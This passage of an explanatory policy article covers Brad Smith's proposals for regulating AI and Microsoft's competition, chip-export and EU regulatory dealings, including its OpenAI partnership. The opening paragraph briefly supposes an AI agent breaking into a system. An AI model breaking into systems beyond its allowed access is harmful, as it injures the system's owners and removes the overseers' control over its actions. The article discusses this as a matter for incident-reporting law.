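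Smith's proposal for incident reports would legally require a company to tell the victim if its AI agent broke into a system, as the law already does after many data breaches. In 2023 he wanted licensed companies to share safety information with a regulator, but he did not propose that they tell victims. The new duty would be simple to explain but awkward for the whole industry, because companies would have to admit their failures to the people most likely to sue. It would work only if companies noticed what their agents had done.

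Smith called government sign-off before release the biggest of the three. Under his 2023 proposal, a developer's own staff and outside experts would have done the testing, and the license would also have covered training and data centers. He now wanted government evaluators to approve frontier models, and compared this with aircraft certification. Approving models is harder than that comparison suggests, because aviation regulators have decades of crash data and agreed standards. People who test an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability, but cannot easily show that it doesn't.

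He wanted Britain to lead because he considers its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models. Microsoft announced work on evaluation with the institute and its American counterpart in May 2026, according to the company's *responsible AI* page. The British government created the institute to test models but did not give it the power to block them. Each country that wanted a sign-off would need to pass a new law.

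Smith told the BBC that voluntary pledges such as the companies' 2026 accord with the White House were a good step but no longer enough. No law requires Microsoft to keep such pledges, and in the United States it can still release a model without government approval.

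## Competition, chip exports and European rules

Competition cases, export limits and European law can reduce Microsoft's sales, so they are a harder test of Smith's view that regulation is good for technology companies than his support for licensing frontier models. A license would mostly have meant extra time and paperwork for Microsoft.

### Competition

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI: $1 billion in 2019, $10 billion in January 2023, and further sums in 2021 and 2024. In return, it became OpenAI's only supplier of computing power and got an exclusive license to most of its technology, and the two companies shared revenue. Microsoft got no right to appoint a director. These terms appear in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc.*, the decision that ended a British inquiry in March 2025.

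Regulators asked whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger because one company can control another without buying it. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, distinguishes three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. It can review a move from one level to a higher one. Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA suspected a higher level of control after November 2023, because Microsoft may have played an important part in the return of OpenAI's fired chief executive, Sam Altman.

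In January 2025, during the fifteen-month inquiry, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing power and kept only a right of first refusal. Six weeks later the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not control, partly because OpenAI now depended less on Microsoft. The CMA therefore had no power to review the deal, and it made no finding on whether the partnership harms competition. The campaign group Foxglove was among the critics of the decision, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

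The European Commission had already dropped its own merger review in 2024. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI but that "the story is not over", as The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership* reported. Her staff then asked about the contract's exclusivity clauses, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case on those clauses, and Microsoft has since given up most of them.

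Microsoft announced new terms with OpenAI in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. After the restructuring, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026.

| | Before January 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | Microsoft only | Any supplier, but OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Any supplier, with Microsoft as the main one |
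| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, usually Azure first |
| Microsoft's license | Exclusive | Exclusive until OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence; model and product rights run to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue share | Both companies pay | Continues until experts confirm artificial general intelligence | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

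Microsoft has less control over OpenAI than it did in 2023 but earns far more from it. Its annual filing reported $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). The next quarter brought in $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Any rule that slows OpenAI now also costs Microsoft money, which makes Smith's support for government sign-off more striking than it was in 2023.

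#### The AI Access Principles

Smith answered the worries about competition with a set of promises. In February 2024, while the British and European reviews were still open, he announced eleven AI Access Principles, which Microsoft described as "a self-regulatory initiative". Among other things, Microsoft promised developers that it would:

- expand its data centers so that they can train and run more models there, including open ones
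- let any application call the models on Azure through public interfaces, even if the application runs on another cloud
- let them sell directly to Azure customers without paying Microsoft a fee
- not use non-public information about their models to compete with them
- let customers move their data to another cloud

The promise about non-public information may be the most valuable. A year later, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US competition regulator, examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and similar deals by Amazon and Google. The staff warned that such partnerships give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others may not have, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. A developer on Azure has no easy way to check that Microsoft is keeping its promise.

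Microsoft did not promise to change what it charges customers who run Windows or Office on a rival's cloud. It promised only to follow whatever laws countries pass on the cost of moving data out of Azure. It also kept its exclusive deal with OpenAI.

Smith recalled announcing similar principles for Windows in 2006, and said a member of the FTC had told him they would have saved Microsoft a lot of trouble if he had announced them ten years earlier. The story is a good argument for making promises early. But the principles he was offering on competition were voluntary, and he had argued in *Tools and Weapons* that voluntary standards do not bind everyone. He did add that the principles were no substitute for the law.

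On the same day, Microsoft announced a partnership that gave Mistral AI, a French developer, computing power and a place to sell its models on Azure. Smith cited the partnership as evidence that Microsoft supports OpenAI's competitors. The deal also included a €15 million investment, which gave Microsoft a financial interest in another of those competitors. The CMA decided in May 2024 that this deal did not qualify for a merger review either.

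#### Cloud licensing

Rivals complain most about Microsoft's software licenses. They say that licensing changes Microsoft made in 2019 make it harder, more expensive or impossible to run some of its products on other clouds. A hospital that depends on Windows then has a reason to choose Azure even if it prefers another cloud. Microsoft replies that some features rely on technology that rival clouds don't have. It has also relaxed its terms for small European cloud providers and reached an agreement with a group that represents them, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). These steps do little to help Amazon and Google, Microsoft's largest competitors.

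The FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported that it continued under President Trump. Most of the agency's questions to Microsoft were about licensing, but about a third concerned AI, including whether the company had canceled its own projects after investing in OpenAI. The FTC also asked whether Microsoft had structured the OpenAI deal to avoid antitrust review, according to Redmondmag's *Trump Administration Continues Sweeping FTC Prove into Microsoft* (2025). In early 2026, the agency sent demands for information to at least half a dozen competitors. Bloomberg Government reported that it had made no final decision by February.

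European regulators have gone further. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Azure and Amazon's cloud should be "gatekeepers", a status that brings extra duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act, even though Azure falls short of the law's size thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026), which would let the CMA intervene in the licensing rules (Digital Watch, *CMA opens Strategic Market Status investigation into Microsoft business software*). The decision is due in February 2027 (The Next Web, *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*).

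### Chip exports and data centers

Microsoft needs advanced chips, mostly from Nvidia, wherever it builds data centers for AI. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted other countries into three groups:

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none.
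- All the others, from Poland and Switzerland to India and the United Arab Emirates, had a basic cap of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each through 2027.

Large American cloud companies could exceed the country caps if they met security standards and qualified as trusted operators. They would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and three quarters in the United States and the allied countries combined, with no more than 7% in any one capped country. This gave Microsoft an advantage over smaller and foreign competitors. Smith first responded that Microsoft could comply and still meet its customers' needs.

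By late February 2025 Smith was asking the Trump administration to keep the rule's security standards and drop its caps. He argued that countries with a cap could not be sure of getting enough American technology and would turn to China, as many had done for 5G mobile networks. In May he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the race between the United States and China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and that the first supplier would be hard to replace. The Commerce Department had already said it would withdraw the rule, and it did so five days after the hearing. Nvidia had also opposed the rule, so Smith was at most partly responsible for its withdrawal.

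Supporters of strict controls point out that China cannot make enough advanced chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most or all of them at home. If so, a country that reached its cap on American chips could buy few Chinese ones instead, at least for a while. Supporters of the rule also feared that Chinese companies would get American chips through smugglers or rent them in foreign data centers. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted to tighten parts of it. Smith's argument is stronger over ten years than over two, because Huawei will presumably make more chips and customers rarely change suppliers once they have built systems on one company's chips.

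The United Arab Emirates shows what Microsoft stood to gain. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, and Smith joined its board. Smith wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft had shipped the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to the country under licenses from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. The older A100 has about a third of the H100's computing power, so the two amounts together come to roughly half of the withdrawn rule's basic cap for one country. The cap alone might not have stopped these shipments, but they would have left less room under it for anyone else's.

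The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft supported a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. That position is consistent with Smith's concern about China, and the bill would also have left more chips for Microsoft.

Chinese AI kept spreading after the caps were gone. In January 2026 Smith told the Financial Times that Chinese companies were overtaking American ones outside the West, helped by cheap open models and state subsidies. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheaper, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report supports Smith's claim that adoption matters, but it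 weakens his explanation. American companies never faced a chip cap and chose Chinese models anyway, so exporting more chips would not by itself win those customers back. Microsoft has also helped distribute Chinese models, putting one from DeepSeek on Azure in January 2025, though Smith told the senators that Microsoft did not allow its own employees to use DeepSeek's app.

At home, Smith's main concern was how quickly Microsoft could build data centers. In January 2025 he wrote that the company would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the fiscal year ending in June, more than half of it in the United States. He asked the Senate for faster permits and more trained electricians. But residents near the sites had begun to object to noise, water use and the effect on their electricity bills. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after local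 opposition.

Smith responded in January 2026 with five promises to communities near Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft would pay enough for electricity to keep its data centers from raising residents' bills, put back more water than it used, train and hire local people, pay its full local property taxes, and fund AI training and local nonprofits. The tax promise is the easiest to check, because a town knows whether a company has asked for a discount. Microsoft can't keep the electricity promise by itself, because state regulators set the rates and have to decide which new power lines and plants a data center made necessary.

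### European rules

The diffusion rule had put ten EU members in the allied group and seventeen in the capped one, which gave Europeans a new reason to worry about depending on American technology. By then, Smith was defending Microsoft in Europe both as a company subject to EU rules and as a supplier subject to US rules.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. It sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Smith has generally supported the law in public. In June 2023 he wrote that Microsoft favored European rules that protected safety and fundamental rights while leaving room for innovation. He was less supportive of bans, and when the Commission considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places in January 2020, he compared it to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel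 would do.

Microsoft lobbied for lighter AI rules in Europe than Smith's speeches suggest. Time reported in June 2023 that Microsoft and Google had argued for putting the strictest duties on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. In May 2023, Smith had asked the US government to license the developers of such systems. Much of the European lobbying took place before ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft may have changed its position by then. Still, the earlier position would have moved legal risk from Microsoft and OpenAI to their customers.

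The law covers general-purpose models despite the lobbying. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties resemble part of what Smith wanted from an American license, though developers do not need permission to release a model. Mistral had fought the duties in late 2023 with help from the French government, which presented the company as a European alternative to the American companies. Some members of the European Parliament were angry when Mistral announced its deal with Microsoft a few months later.

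The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign once it had read the text, and it did. Signing was a fairly easy way to show good will, because the legal duties apply even to companies that refuse, such as Meta, and those that sign can prove more simply that they comply. But it meant accepting outside evaluation of the riskiest models, which Smith had proposed in 2023.

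The duties for high-risk uses have not started. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of them were due, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. DigitalEurope, a trade association to which Microsoft belongs, had pressed for more time because the technical standards were not ready. Smith does not seem to have campaigned for the delay himself, and Microsoft may not have shared DigitalEurope's position. The postponed duties cover uses of AI, which is where Microsoft's lobbyists had said the law should apply.

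Smith has been more outspoken on Europe's dependence on American companies. In April 2025 he announced five European digital commitments, which included 40% more data center capacity in two years and a board of European nationals to oversee the company's data centers there. He promised that Microsoft would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments. Microsoft would also store backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running if it lost in court.

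Two events soon tested the commitments. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the US had sanctioned, had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself, but this left open what would happen to the next sanctioned official. In June a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. His answer was accurate, because American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

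European fears grew in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Nolan reported that one French politician compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and that a British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost important technology overnight. Smith replied that they had misread the order. He said the government had wanted to take the model away from everyone, and had used an export control only after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model. He accepted that American companies and their government now had to prove they were reliable, because customers abroad would not buy without "certainty of supply".

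Smith was probably right about Washington's motive, but a hospital that loses a system it depends on is harmed whatever the motive. Microsoft's 2025 commitments do not cover this case. Microsoft can challenge an order to shut down its European cloud, and the backup code in Switzerland might keep that cloud running, but neither would restore European customers' access to another company's model if Washington took it off the market.
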